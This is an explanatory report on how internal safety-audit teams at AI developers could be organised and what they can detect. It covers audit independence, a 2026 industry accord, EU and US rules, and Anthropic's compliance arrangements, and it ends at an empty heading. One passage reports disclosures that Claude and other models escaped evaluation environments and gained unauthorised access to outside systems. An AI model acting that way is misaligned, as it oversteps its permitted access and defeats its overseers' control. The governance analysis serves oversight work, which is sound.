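# Independent safety-audit units inside AI developers: how they are organised and what they can detect

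## What an audit unit without line authority is

An audit unit is a team inside a company that checks whether the company's controls work and whether people follow them, and reports what it finds. It does not run the controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces internal auditing to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, finance and the public sector. Some developers of advanced AI models now have, or have promised, a comparable team to check their safety rules. Such a team normally lacks line authority over the people it checks, which means it has no right to give them orders, set their priorities or judge their performance.

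In a hypothetical case, an AI developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which tests and safeguards. The framework requires the developer to evaluate every new model's ability to help with cyberattacks before releasing it. A product team plans to launch a new model on Thursday. On Monday, an auditor reading release records for another purpose notices that the evaluation will take nine more days.

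The auditor can open the test logs and the approval history and look for an exception, which is a recorded permission to depart from the rule in this one case. If someone with the authority to grant an exception has done so, the team is within the rules, though the auditor may still doubt the reason given. If there is no exception, the auditor can write a finding (a conclusion that a control is missing, ineffective or not followed), send it to the team's managers and demand a reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the head of the audit unit can go to the senior executives and then to the board.

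An audit unit without line authority cannot itself stop a launch. Its auditors cannot order engineers to wait, pull a model from the release system or lower a product manager's year-end rating. The decision to hold a model belongs to someone with authority over the team.

The auditor also has little time to act. Gomez and colleagues list a deployment without its required safety sign-off among the events that justify an unscheduled review, but the rapid reviews they describe take six to eight weeks. Boards typically meet about once a quarter. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the profession's main rulebook, notes that heads of audit and board members often talk between meetings, sometimes informally. When a deployment is imminent, a phone call to a board member is probably more useful than any report.

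### Neighbouring roles

A safety research team studies how models behave and builds evaluations and safeguards. In the example, it may well be the team running the unfinished evaluation. Its members know far more about the model than the auditor does, but if they also told the board whether the company's evaluations were sound, they would be assessing their own work.

A compliance adviser explains to the product team what the framework requires and may help it draft a request for an exception. The Institute of Internal Auditors distinguishes this kind of advice from assurance, which is a statement meant to increase other people's confidence that an activity meets set criteria. Auditors may provide both. Advice helps the team make its decision, while assurance mainly serves the people who oversee the team.

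A release gate is a point at which work may not proceed until a named person or body approves it. That person or body can stop an upcoming launch. The auditor examines the gate as one more control, checking who approved earlier launches, on what evidence, and whether anyone bypassed the gate.

An audit unit with the power to approve decisions could not report credibly on whether its own approvals were sound. The Institute of Internal Auditors treats an audit of an area for which the head of audit is responsible as a threat to independence. Even if the head of audit ran another activity only temporarily, an independent third party must provide assurance over it for 12 months afterwards. A unit without line authority can therefore judge decisions in which it has no stake, though the value of its judgement depends on whether anyone acts on it.

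Outside evaluators are further removed from a developer's internal workings. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, has examined models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. This kind of work focuses on the model, and an evaluator who has tested it thoroughly may know nothing about how the company grants exceptions. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at AI developers covered organisational controls or compliance with safety frameworks. An embedded assessor works for an outside organisation but has access to the developer's systems and staff, and so can see more of what an auditor would see.

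The term "internal audit" causes some confusion because it has two meanings, which Schuett (2024) distinguishes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. In corporate governance, it means a specific function that is independent of senior management and reports to the board on how well the company manages risk. More loosely, it means any audit carried out by insiders. A team that checks safety rules but answers only to an executive is an audit unit only in the loose sense.

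### Who answers to whom

The strict sense depends on distinguishing two reporting lines. The functional line covers the unit's plan and findings, and the administrative line covers budget, pay and daily management. Under Institute of Internal Auditors rules, the functional line runs to the board, which approves the unit's charter and plan and authorises the appointment and removal of its head. The board and the unit should meet at least once a year without executives present. The administrative line usually runs to management, preferably to the chief executive.

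The institute defines independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the unit's ability to do its work without bias. Its examples include managers restricting access to records or staff, pressing auditors to suppress or change a finding, and cutting the budget until the unit can no longer do the work set out in its charter. It also gives a structural example, in which the head of audit reports administratively to the finance chief and audits the treasury, which the finance chief also runs. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a head of audit who answers to the executive in charge of launches and audits those launches.

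These protections have gaps. The board approves the unit's budget but only gives senior management input on the pay and performance of the unit's head, so executives still influence the pay of the person who audits them. Where a company has no governing body, the Institute of Internal Auditors lets the head of the organisation or its senior managers count as the board, which leaves little separation between the unit and management. The current rules took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors. They are professional rules, and a developer can call a team "audit" without following them.

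Reporting lines also cross among the people under audit. *The Matrix Organization* (Stuckenbruck, 1979) describes a structure that American aerospace firms developed in the 1950s and 1960s, in which people answer to two bosses, usually one for their specialism and one for their project. On an organisation chart, a solid line normally joins a person to their boss and a dotted line marks a weaker tie, but in a true matrix both lines are solid. The engineer running the cyber evaluation might have one boss in the safety department and another on the product, and the two will want different things. Stuckenbruck warned that project managers may press too hard on time and cost, while specialist managers may pursue technical excellence even if it delays the project.

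The auditor has no line authority and has to work out which of the two managers made the decision. That can be hard to tell from the organisation chart because, in Stuckenbruck's view, the two probably seldom have equal power in practice. Identifying who decided also matters because a finding that each manager regards as the other's business may get no answer from either.

The three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes, sorts these roles by their relation to risk. As Schuett explains it, the teams that make and sell the product form the first line and are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. Specialists in fields such as compliance or security form the second line, which helps the product teams but also monitors and challenges them. Internal audit is the third line and reports to the board on how well the other two are doing. Non-executive directors work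 part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. The head of audit can tell them how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is.

Most listed companies use the three lines of defence model, though it has critics. At an AI developer, building and checking may be hard to separate. Schuett observes that the people who develop an AI model often evaluate it too, which leaves the checking to those with the strongest reasons to release it.

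### The audit cycle

The cycle begins with a charter, which sets out the unit's mandate, scope and place in the company. The head of audit drafts it and the board approves it. At this stage the unit needs a great deal from the board and the executives, but nothing from the product team. The charter should also establish how auditors get access to the records, people and premises they need. If it covered only published policies, auditors would have no clear right to read the messages in which people agree to set those policies aside.

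Next the unit lists everything it could audit, which the profession calls the audit universe. Gomez and colleagues build theirs by tracing how a harm might come about and noting each control along the way. For a catastrophic cyberattack by outside users, the list includes the capability evaluation, the classifiers that block dangerous outputs, monitoring after release, incident response and the decision to deploy. The unit can list only what it knows about, so at this step it starts to depend on the goodwill of others. If executives grant exceptions by word of mouth, that process will be missing from the list until somebody mentions it.

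The unit uses the list to draw up a plan that concentrates effort where the remaining risk looks highest. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires a risk assessment at least once a year and the board's approval of the plan. The head of audit must also explain to the board why any high-risk area is missing from the plan. The auditors may use managers' own accounts of their risks in planning only if they have concluded that the company's risk management works. The sample plan in Gomez and colleagues gives 100 days to the cyber evaluation, 100 to the classifiers and 80 to incident response. If audits take that long, a small unit will leave a good deal unexamined in any year.

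Then comes fieldwork, in which auditors compare what the rule demands with what happened. They ask whether a control would work if people followed it, and whether people do follow it. The second question is where cooperation counts for most. Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds:

- structural, such as organisation charts and policies
- procedural, such as system documentation and evaluation methods
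- operational, such as interviews and incident records
- technical, such as logs, test results and the model itself

They argue that without operational evidence, an auditor can confirm that a sensible rule exists but not whether it works in practice. Without technical evidence, the auditor cannot provide assurance about the model. An auditor who lacks enough access should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion.

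In the Thursday case, auditors can find the unfinished evaluation in the release system without anyone's help, provided that engineers built the system to keep such records. But unless the manager or the evaluator tells them, they won't learn that the manager said on a call not to worry about it. Schuett cites research by Merhout and Havelka on information technology audits, in which quick replies, honest communication and support from senior management are among the factors that determine an audit's quality. The institute classes late or withheld information as interference, but the auditor's remedy is again to tell the board.

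A finding compares the facts with the rule and gives the cause, the effect and a priority. For the launch, it might read: "The framework requires a complete cyber evaluation before release. Three days before launch, the evaluation still had nine days to run and no exception was on file. The launch calendar does not account for the evaluation schedule. The company may release a model whose cyber capabilities it does not know." The cause is the hardest part to get right. It usually lies in how a team works, and the Institute of Internal Auditors expects auditors to look for it together with the managers concerned.

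Those managers can then accept the recommendation, propose another remedy or dispute the finding. If they dispute it, both sides may attach a statement to the report. The report must name the people responsible for dealing with the finding and the date by which they plan to finish. Managers can still qualify what they promise. In the sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, a developer has deleted incident logs before investigators could use them, and management promises a change by the first quarter, "subject to legal review".

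During follow-up, the auditors ask about progress, retest where the risk justifies it, and obtain an explanation for any missed deadline, but other people are wholly responsible for the repair itself.

If the managers will not act, the head of audit escalates, first to senior management and then to the board. Slow progress can count as a decision to accept the risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors says that the head of audit is not responsible for resolving the risk, but should document the reason for concern, management's reason for not acting, the date, and the name of the person who accepted the risk. Recording the name probably gives the unit much of its practical influence, since a manager who would readily neglect an evaluation may hesitate to be named as accepting the risk. Escalation does not depend on the audited team's goodwill, but it does require a board that reads what it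 receives and is willing to overrule an executive.

### Uneven application and legitimate discretion

Uneven application occurs when a company enforces the same rule more strictly on some teams, people or products than on others whose cases carry the same risk. This is a separate question from whether one team broke a rule.

Suppose that in March the team behind the company's flagship assistant asks to launch with five days of evaluation outstanding, and an executive agrees the same afternoon. In April a smaller team asks to do the same with a product that uses the same model and safeguards, will reach a similar audience, and has five days of the same evaluation left. The executive refuses, although the risk gives no reason to treat the two requests differently.

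If the March release instead went to forty employees under close monitoring and the April release was for the public, granting the first request and refusing the second may be legitimate discretion, because the cases differ in risk. The executive must still give a reason, because internal use can also cause harm. Gomez and colleagues count internal misuse and theft among the dangers that arise before public release.

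A useful way to test an exception is to check whether the recorded reason describes the risk, and whether another team would have been granted an exception for the same reason. "The customer is important" fails the first part. If a safety framework openly listed commercial urgency as a ground for exceptions, an executive who granted them to every team on that ground would be applying the rule evenly, and any objection would be to the rule itself.

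An auditor who looks at one launch at a time may miss favouritism between teams, since each exception can seem reasonable by itself. To detect it, the unit has to compare cases across teams, using records of refusals as well as exceptions and a measure of risk fixed before each decision. A statistical test can then show whether the gap between teams is larger than chance would produce. The hardest cases to find are those in which nobody asked for an exception. A favoured team may have skipped the evaluation without telling anyone, or a less favoured one may have assumed the answer would be no. How auditors divide their time can also mislead them. If they spend 100 days with one team and none with another, they will find more breaches in the first even when both behave alike.

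## The internal audit team that AI developers have promised

In September 2026 six companies promised to set up internal teams that look much like audit units. They did so in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the people who signed it on 29 September: President Donald Trump, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term here doesn't indicate how capable a model is.

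The companies seem to have written much of the text themselves. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated a draft. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape it. Meta declined to comment to Politico, but Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was a start and that the industry might do more. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch at which the executives agreed the text, but neither company signed it.

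Each signatory undertook to put in place four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and ensures that someone deals with any problems
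- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that hears from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed

In the three lines model, the internal audit team would be the third line. The Accord does not separate the first two lines, so a company could let the people who build a model run every control on it.

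None of this has legal force. Business Standard reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The Accord's text leaves open whether governments should later turn it into law. The Accord has a precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that President Biden brokered with AI companies in 2023, which the law firm Crowell & Moring mentions in its analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

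The Accord originally had no timetable, but on 3 December the companies agreed some dates with Trump's AI task force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes these as official deadlines. The White House used softer wording for the board committee's review of compliance, saying the companies "will aim" to have it done by 31 January.

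On this schedule, a team may exist for a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against. It could use that month to draft a charter, list the controls and arrange access to records. But it could also end up helping to write the standards, and would then later be judging controls it had helped design.

### Checking controls and fixing problems

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the sentence on the internal team, which companies will empower to make sure that their safeguards and monitoring work "as intended" and "that any issues are remediated". The sentence doesn't specify who does the remediating, and readers have understood it differently. Crowell & Moring's lawyers write that the team will "fix any issues", Business Standard that it will ensure someone addresses them, and Mascellino that it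 will check that remediation has taken place.

Fixing issues, getting them fixed and checking that they have been fixed are different jobs. Suppose a developer uses a classifier to block instructions for cyberattacks, and the internal team finds that it misses many requests written in Portuguese. A team that fixes issues would retrain the classifier itself. A team that gets issues fixed would make the engineers retrain it, which requires authority over the engineers or the support of somebody who has it. A team that checks would write a finding, wait for the engineers and then test the classifier again. Only the last arrangement fits easily with the Institute of Internal Auditors' rules, because those rules leave the repair to managers.

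An audit team that repairs the classifier has to assess its own work at the next audit. Its members have chosen the new training data, decided how many harmless requests the classifier may block by mistake, and told the board that the gap has closed. If attackers get through in Polish six months later, the auditors should report that their own repair was too narrow, and they might well do so. But a board reading a clean report couldn't tell whether the classifier was sound or the auditors were reluctant to admit a mistake, so the report would give it little assurance.

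The duty to repair could also affect what auditors look for. Each finding would add to the auditors' own workload, so an audit team with a long backlog would have a reason to rate new problems as minor or to look where repairs are easy. Auditors could then apply standards unevenly, even without meaning to favour any product team. A product team with old, tangled systems could receive fewer findings than one with simple systems, because the auditors would not want to fix its problems.

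Auditors with the power to order repairs would also take part in launch decisions that they would normally review afterwards. For example, closing the Portuguese gap may delay a launch or lock out security researchers with legitimate questions, and whoever orders the repair has decided that it is worth those drawbacks.

There is nevertheless a reasonable case for letting auditors fix the problems they find. It could speed up repairs. If an auditor reports a hole in a safeguard and managers take three weeks to reply, users can exploit it in the meantime. People who can tell why a classifier fails can also often repair it, and a company that employs few of them may not want to confine them to writing reports.

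The argument from responsibility seems even stronger. Under the profession's rules, a head of audit who has told the board about a problem and recorded who accepted the risk has done the job, even if the problem remains. A team that must make sure problems are fixed has to keep pursuing them after that point. This partly answers the worry that a unit without line authority produces accurate reports that change nothing.

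The external auditor might then review whatever the internal team has repaired. The Institute of Internal Auditors already requires similar independent third-party assurance over activities that the head of audit has recently run. Such a review depends on the external auditor's independence, but Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped to design the controls under review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and might gain from stricter qualifications, but the omission is real. If one firm advised the internal team on a repair and then assessed the result, the external check would fail for the same reason as the internal one.

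A narrower reading of the Accord avoids most of these problems. The board committee also has to ensure that problems are fixed, and it has the authority to insist. The internal team could therefore leave repairs to others, but track and retest each one and go to the committee if managers stall. The clause on the committee refers to "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the drafters thought of the internal team as auditors. For urgent cases, a company could let the team suspend a feature for a day or two while someone with line authority decided what to do. That would still give the team a limited power over operations, and the external auditor should examine how the team used it.

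### What the Accord leaves to the companies

The right to report to a board committee gives the team part of a functional reporting line. The four layers do not specify who appoints or removes the team's head, who sets its budget, or which records it may open. A chief executive could staff the team with people from the product department and set their pay without breaking the promise as written.

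Some of the language also favours a limited kind of checking, because a control can operate "as intended" and still be applied unevenly. If a release gate lets the chief executive grant exceptions, each exception counts as the gate working as intended. The internal team could truthfully report that every gate was working even if nine out of ten exceptions went to the flagship product. To notice this, the team would have to treat the granting of exceptions as a control in its own right and check whether similar cases were decided the same way. The minimum standards due in January 2027 would be an obvious place to require that.

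The White House added to the uncertainty in the December announcement when it said that the internal team and the external auditor would "monitor model safety", as quoted by CNA. Monitoring models is one of the controls that the internal team should be checking. This may just be loose wording in a press statement, but a company that took it literally could rename its existing monitoring group as the audit team and leave nobody to check the monitoring.

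The team will also have to audit safety staff. Mascellino connects the Accord's language on hacking with recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. These failures happened during testing, which an internal team would not have examined if it reviewed product launches and trusted the people who run the tests.

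### Rules in Europe, California and Illinois

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) separates checking from fixing more clearly than the Accord does. Companies may choose whether to sign it, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Its chapter on safety and security covers providers of the most capable models and deals with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that such models could cause. It asks them to assign four responsibilities:

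- oversight, which belongs to the board in its supervisory role or a committee of it
- ownership, which belongs to the managers whose activities produce the risk
- support and monitoring, which belongs to an executive who does not also run the core business that produces the risk
- assurance, which belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit

The person in charge of assurance tells the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. An internal audit function "or equivalent" supports that person. The manager who owns the cyber risk would repair the faulty classifier, and the head of audit would tell the board whether the company finds and closes such gaps well enough.

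Under the Code, companies should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and let employees challenge decisions about risk. The Code's weakness is its use of vague words like "equivalent" and "appropriate". A large company almost certainly has an audit department already. Adding AI safety to that department's duties would meet the Code's wording, but would provide little assurance if its staff have spent their careers on payroll and procurement.

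California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure its implementation, but each developer chooses its own practices and does not have to set up an audit unit. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

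The Accord could gain some legal force indirectly, through SB 53. A developer that described its internal team in the framework it publishes under that law would have a legal duty to run the team as described, although a developer that left the team out could still disband it. Whether the companies amend their frameworks in 2027 will therefore be a fair indication of how committed they are to the promise.

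SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it to report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any who are accused in a report.

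Such a channel can give an auditor the evidence that is hardest to get. In the hypothetical Thursday launch, there was no record of the call on which a manager said not to worry, but the evaluator who heard the remark could now report it anonymously. Because a developer must comply with its own framework, skipping an evaluation that the framework promises may itself be a breach. A product engineer on the same call might not qualify, since the right depends on what a person's job involves.

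Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits starting in 2028. Those auditors will depend heavily on the records that companies choose to keep before then. For example, if a company hasn't recorded refused requests for exceptions, auditors will be unable to compare them with the ones that executives granted. An internal team could make sure that such records exist, but it might equally come to see its job as passing the outside audit, and spend the preceding months helping product teams tidy their files.

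More rules may follow. Crowell & Moring's analysis mentions new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which might eventually supply part of what Desai finds missing, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that covers internal risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation. The signatories have promised to meet regularly and set common standards, though the law firm warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between developers to slow AI development. Lawyers worried about such suits may prefer each company to write its own rules for its internal team, which would make the results hard to compare.

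### Schuett's case for internal audit

Before any of these companies signed the Accord, Schuett argued for an audit function that reports to the board. He reasoned that dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably and go unnoticed, that developers have trouble preventing harm once they have deployed a model, that models can spread quickly, and that the size of the risks is inherently hard to estimate. A board therefore needs good information about whether the company's risk management works, and Schuett saw little sign that developers were following established practice.

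Besides informing directors, an internal audit function could find risk management practices that do not work and be a contact point for whistleblowers. The whistleblowing role fits well with SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, because an audit unit that runs the channel would hear about informal exceptions soon enough to look for similar ones.

The argument relies a good deal on practice in other industries, and the analogy has limits. An auditor checking a bank's accounts can often recalculate a figure to see whether it is right, but no comparable calculation shows whether a cyber evaluation would have detected a dangerous capability. An AI developer's auditor can confirm that staff ran every test in the procedure, in the right order and on the right model, and still not know whether the procedure measures anything useful. Schuett claims only that internal audit is an obvious first step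 that companies should take, even if it proves insufficient. That claim still holds, but a board should not treat confirmation that staff followed the procedure as assurance that the model is safe.

He also names three limitations. Internal audit adds friction, senior management can capture it, and its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice.

Some friction is desirable, since launching without a required evaluation ought to be harder than launching with one. But much of the friction falls on safety staff, who are responsible for many of the controls that auditors examine and must find the records, sit for interviews and answer the findings. If five evaluators each lose two weeks to an audit, the company loses ten weeks of evaluation work, while the product team may barely be affected. An audit plan ought to account for this staff time, and auditors can reduce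 it by using logs that the release system already produces.

Auditors can be captured without being threatened. Those who expect to return to a product team in two years have reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and those who hear about the company mainly from executives may come to see its risks as the executives do. The Accord's deadline makes capture more likely. Companies had three months from signing to form their teams, and the quickest way to find people who understand the controls is to transfer those who built them. The Institute of Internal Auditors presumes that auditors' objectivity is impaired when they audit an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. Under that rule, transferred engineers could not audit some of the controls they know best until late 2027.

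The third limitation is probably the hardest to fix quickly. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence, but neither skill is enough to assess everything. A team of only researchers may test a classifier very well but never ask who approved turning it off for one customer. Former bank auditors would probably ask, but could have trouble judging the technical reason they were given.

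### Four choices in setting up a team

Gomez and colleagues compare ways to set up an internal audit function. The options differ in what the function covers, whether its auditors are employees or outsiders, how often they audit and how much they may see.

They distinguish controls at the level of the model, the surrounding system and the company's governance. The capability evaluation belongs to the model level, the classifier and the monitoring of users to the system level, and launch decisions to the governance level. A unit that covers all three can trace a failure from one level to another. For instance, it may find that a weak classifier stayed in use because nobody was assigned to review it. But covering all three takes more time. The three audits in their sample plan total 280 days. If those are days of one person's work, and an auditor has about 200 working days a year after leave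 and training, the three audits would occupy 1.4 people for a year.

A small team must therefore leave some work out. With two or three people, it would probably add most by starting with governance controls and borrowing technical help when a case depends on how a model behaves. Others pay less attention to these controls, and auditors can examine many of them using approval records and interviews. Such checks would also show whether the company applies its controls unevenly. Model-level work concerns the danger more directly, but evaluators inside and outside the company may already be doing it.

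A company can employ its auditors, outsource the function entirely, or combine an in-house team with outside specialists, which internal auditors call co-sourcing. Employees know the systems and hear about problems informally, but they depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm has other clients, so it can more easily risk annoying one of them, although it still wants its contract renewed. It also knows less about how the company works, and the company has to trust more people with its secrets.

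Co-sourcing looks like the best fit for the Accord. The companies promised an internal team, which seems to rule out outsourcing the whole function, and few of them will find enough people with both kinds of skill by the deadline. But they would need to keep the co-sourced specialists separate from the external auditor, because a firm that supplied both would be assessing its own people.

More frequent audits help a unit keep up with new models but leave less time for each audit. An audit that takes 100 working days would occupy one auditor for about five months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Auditing the evaluation procedure makes more sense than auditing a single model, since the next model will go through much the same procedure. A unit can also run automated checks in addition to its planned audits and unscheduled reviews.

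An automated check might compare the launch calendar with the evaluation schedule every night. It would have found the nine missing days the night after someone entered the Thursday launch date, when there was still time to move it. But if product managers learn that the auditors' script catches every scheduling error, they may stop checking for themselves. The script would then be one of the company's controls, run by the auditors. The auditors could avoid this by handing the script over to the release team and periodically checking that it still works.

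Auditors who can inspect the model, the results of dangerous-capability tests and a list of unrepaired weaknesses can provide much more assurance than those who see only policies, but they also become targets for anyone who wants to steal that information. A company can often reduce this risk without weakening the audit. Auditors rarely need a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Usually they only need to run tests on a secured machine, or watch someone else run tests they have chosen. The company can also log what auditors open, as it should for everyone else with similar access.

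How auditors obtain records also affects what they find. If they have to ask a product team for its approval history, the team learns what they are interested in and can decide which messages count as relevant. Standing permission to read every team's history avoids this. It also lets auditors compare teams on the same evidence, whereas requests would tend to produce fuller files from cooperative teams. Executives may resist this access more than any technical test, because the approval history records their own decisions.

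Each of the four choices limits the others. Frequent checks are hard to outsource because an outside firm would need permanent access. A broad scope requires more specialists, which exposes sensitive material to more people. A developer that is very worried about theft may settle on a small in-house team with deep access and a narrow audit plan. That is defensible as long as the board knows which controls nobody has examined.

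### Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Microsoft

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have promised an internal team through the Accord. Anthropic already has a compliance officer and a trust that helps choose its directors, and OpenAI has an internal advisory group and a board safety committee. At the December meeting, the White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI among the signatories. The frameworks these companies published in 2025, before the Accord, give some idea of what a new team would be joining.

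The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework relied on internal councils. When a model reached a capability level that called for a response, bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response plan. The same council would periodically review the framework's implementation. A body that approves plans and then reviews their implementation has the conflict of interest described above, so an internal team that examined the council's decisions would add a check that the framework lacked.

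Nvidia's published approach to frontier risk gave separate risk management teams the authority to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions. That is more power than an audit unit has, so an auditor should examine those teams too. Nvidia is best known for its chips, but it also trains models, and the Accord's controls would apply to those models.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 provided for risk owners, who are responsible for dealing with particular risks. In the three lines model, they belong to the first line. They would naturally receive an auditor's findings, and xAI could not count them as the internal audit team without asking them to check their own work.

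Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 left the review of a model's risk to senior decision-makers. Meta also refused to sign the EU Code that year, so the Accord commits it to a kind of internal check that it had declined to promise in Europe. Capture is a particular concern at Meta because Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so the independent directors who receive the team's reports would owe their seats to the executive they might have to overrule.

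Microsoft, by contrast, signed the EU Code but not the Accord. Its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 had already put AI safety within the scope of the company's independent internal audit and board oversight, and it let employees report concerns about the framework anonymously. On paper, this is closer to internal audit in the strict sense than anything in the other four companies' frameworks. How well it works in practice depends on how many days Microsoft's auditors spend on frontier models, whether they can read every product team's records, and what happened to their last few findings.

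## Anthropic: a compliance officer, staff reports and a trust

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that sabotages the company's safety work. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and has revised it at least eight times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

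Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy puts an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than an audit unit, in charge of compliance and asks staff to report suspected breaches. Some of the results go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The officer is Anthropic's main check on compliance and also approves decisions to develop and release models, so the officer can stop a launch, which an audit unit cannot do.

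### From a suspicion to the board

Many of the promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report sets out what the company's models can do, which safeguards it has in place and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Suppose a Risk Report says that the company constantly monitors the AI agents that write code internally, and an engineer then hears that one research team turned the monitoring off for two weeks to finish a project on time.

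That may not be a breach. Anthropic has promised either to keep its practices in line with the Risk Report or to track noteworthy deviations and report them, usually in the next Risk Report. If someone recorded the two weeks and the company intends to disclose them, the team has kept to the policy. The engineer therefore needs to find out whether a record exists, preferably without accusing anyone. Anthropic's online log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a revised noncompliance policy that lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. Staff received the revised version in February 2026 and the public in March.

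If there is no record, the engineer can make a formal report, either anonymously or by name. AIWI, a whistleblowing group that analysed the noncompliance policy, found that Anthropic uses NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, for anonymous reports. Staff can choose who receives the report, and the choices include the officer and at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

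The company must then investigate promptly, though the policy sets no deadline. It must also correct the problem if the report proves right, and document what it found. The officer would normally investigate, since addressing reports is one of the officer's listed duties.

The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must also tell the board promptly and may tell the public. The compliance officer, who makes the judgement calls on how the policy applies, probably also decides whether two unmonitored weeks are a material risk. Even if the officer decides they are not, the directors should learn of the report within about three months, though an entry that read only "one report on monitoring, resolved" would give them little reason to ask about it.

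Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to people who report, and any non-disparagement clause it offers must leave them free to raise safety concerns. Anonymity may be harder to guarantee, because if only five people knew that the monitoring was off, the team's manager could probably guess who reported it. The protection is also limited, because according to AIWI the noncompliance policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published.

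Staff reports are a patchy way to detect uneven application. The engineer knows about one team and cannot check whether the company refused a similar request from another. Teams with more safety-minded members also tend to produce more reports, even if they break fewer rules. An investigator could correct for this by checking every team's monitoring logs whenever a report concerns one team, but the policy does not require it.

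### The officer's other job

The Responsible Scaling Policy does not name the officer. According to AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the role in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was then chief technology officer. Kaplan probably still held the post in April 2026, when thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* listed the chief science officer among those who could veto big advances in capability.

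Kaplan's two jobs make him a powerful compliance officer. As a co-founder, he can find staff for an unfinished evaluation, and few product managers would ignore his requests. When he thinks a launch should wait, he can act on that himself instead of relying on others to act on a written finding.

Combining these roles makes the officer less independent, because he interprets the policy, approves launches under it, oversees its implementation and also handles complaints that someone has broken it. If an employee reports that a model was released on weak evidence, the officer may be investigating a decision he approved. The Institute of Internal Auditors would treat that as auditing one's own work. Complaints about the officer's conduct must go to a board member, but this helps only if the employee realises that the complaint is about the officer. A report about "the evaluation team" might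 never reach the board member, even if the officer had accepted the team's results.

Kaplan's other job adds a second conflict. As chief science officer, he has professional reasons to want research to move quickly, and as a co-founder he presumably owns a good deal of stock in a company that was preparing to go public in November 2026. This doesn't show that he has made any bad decisions, but when he tells directors that all is well, he is vouching partly for his own decisions.

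Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy, though it does not specify who conducts them. About once a year it commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. In May 2024 the company said it might eventually build a dedicated internal audit function, and it has since promised an internal team under the White House Accord. That team ought to examine the officer's decisions, which it would struggle to do if it reported to him.

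### Critics inside the company

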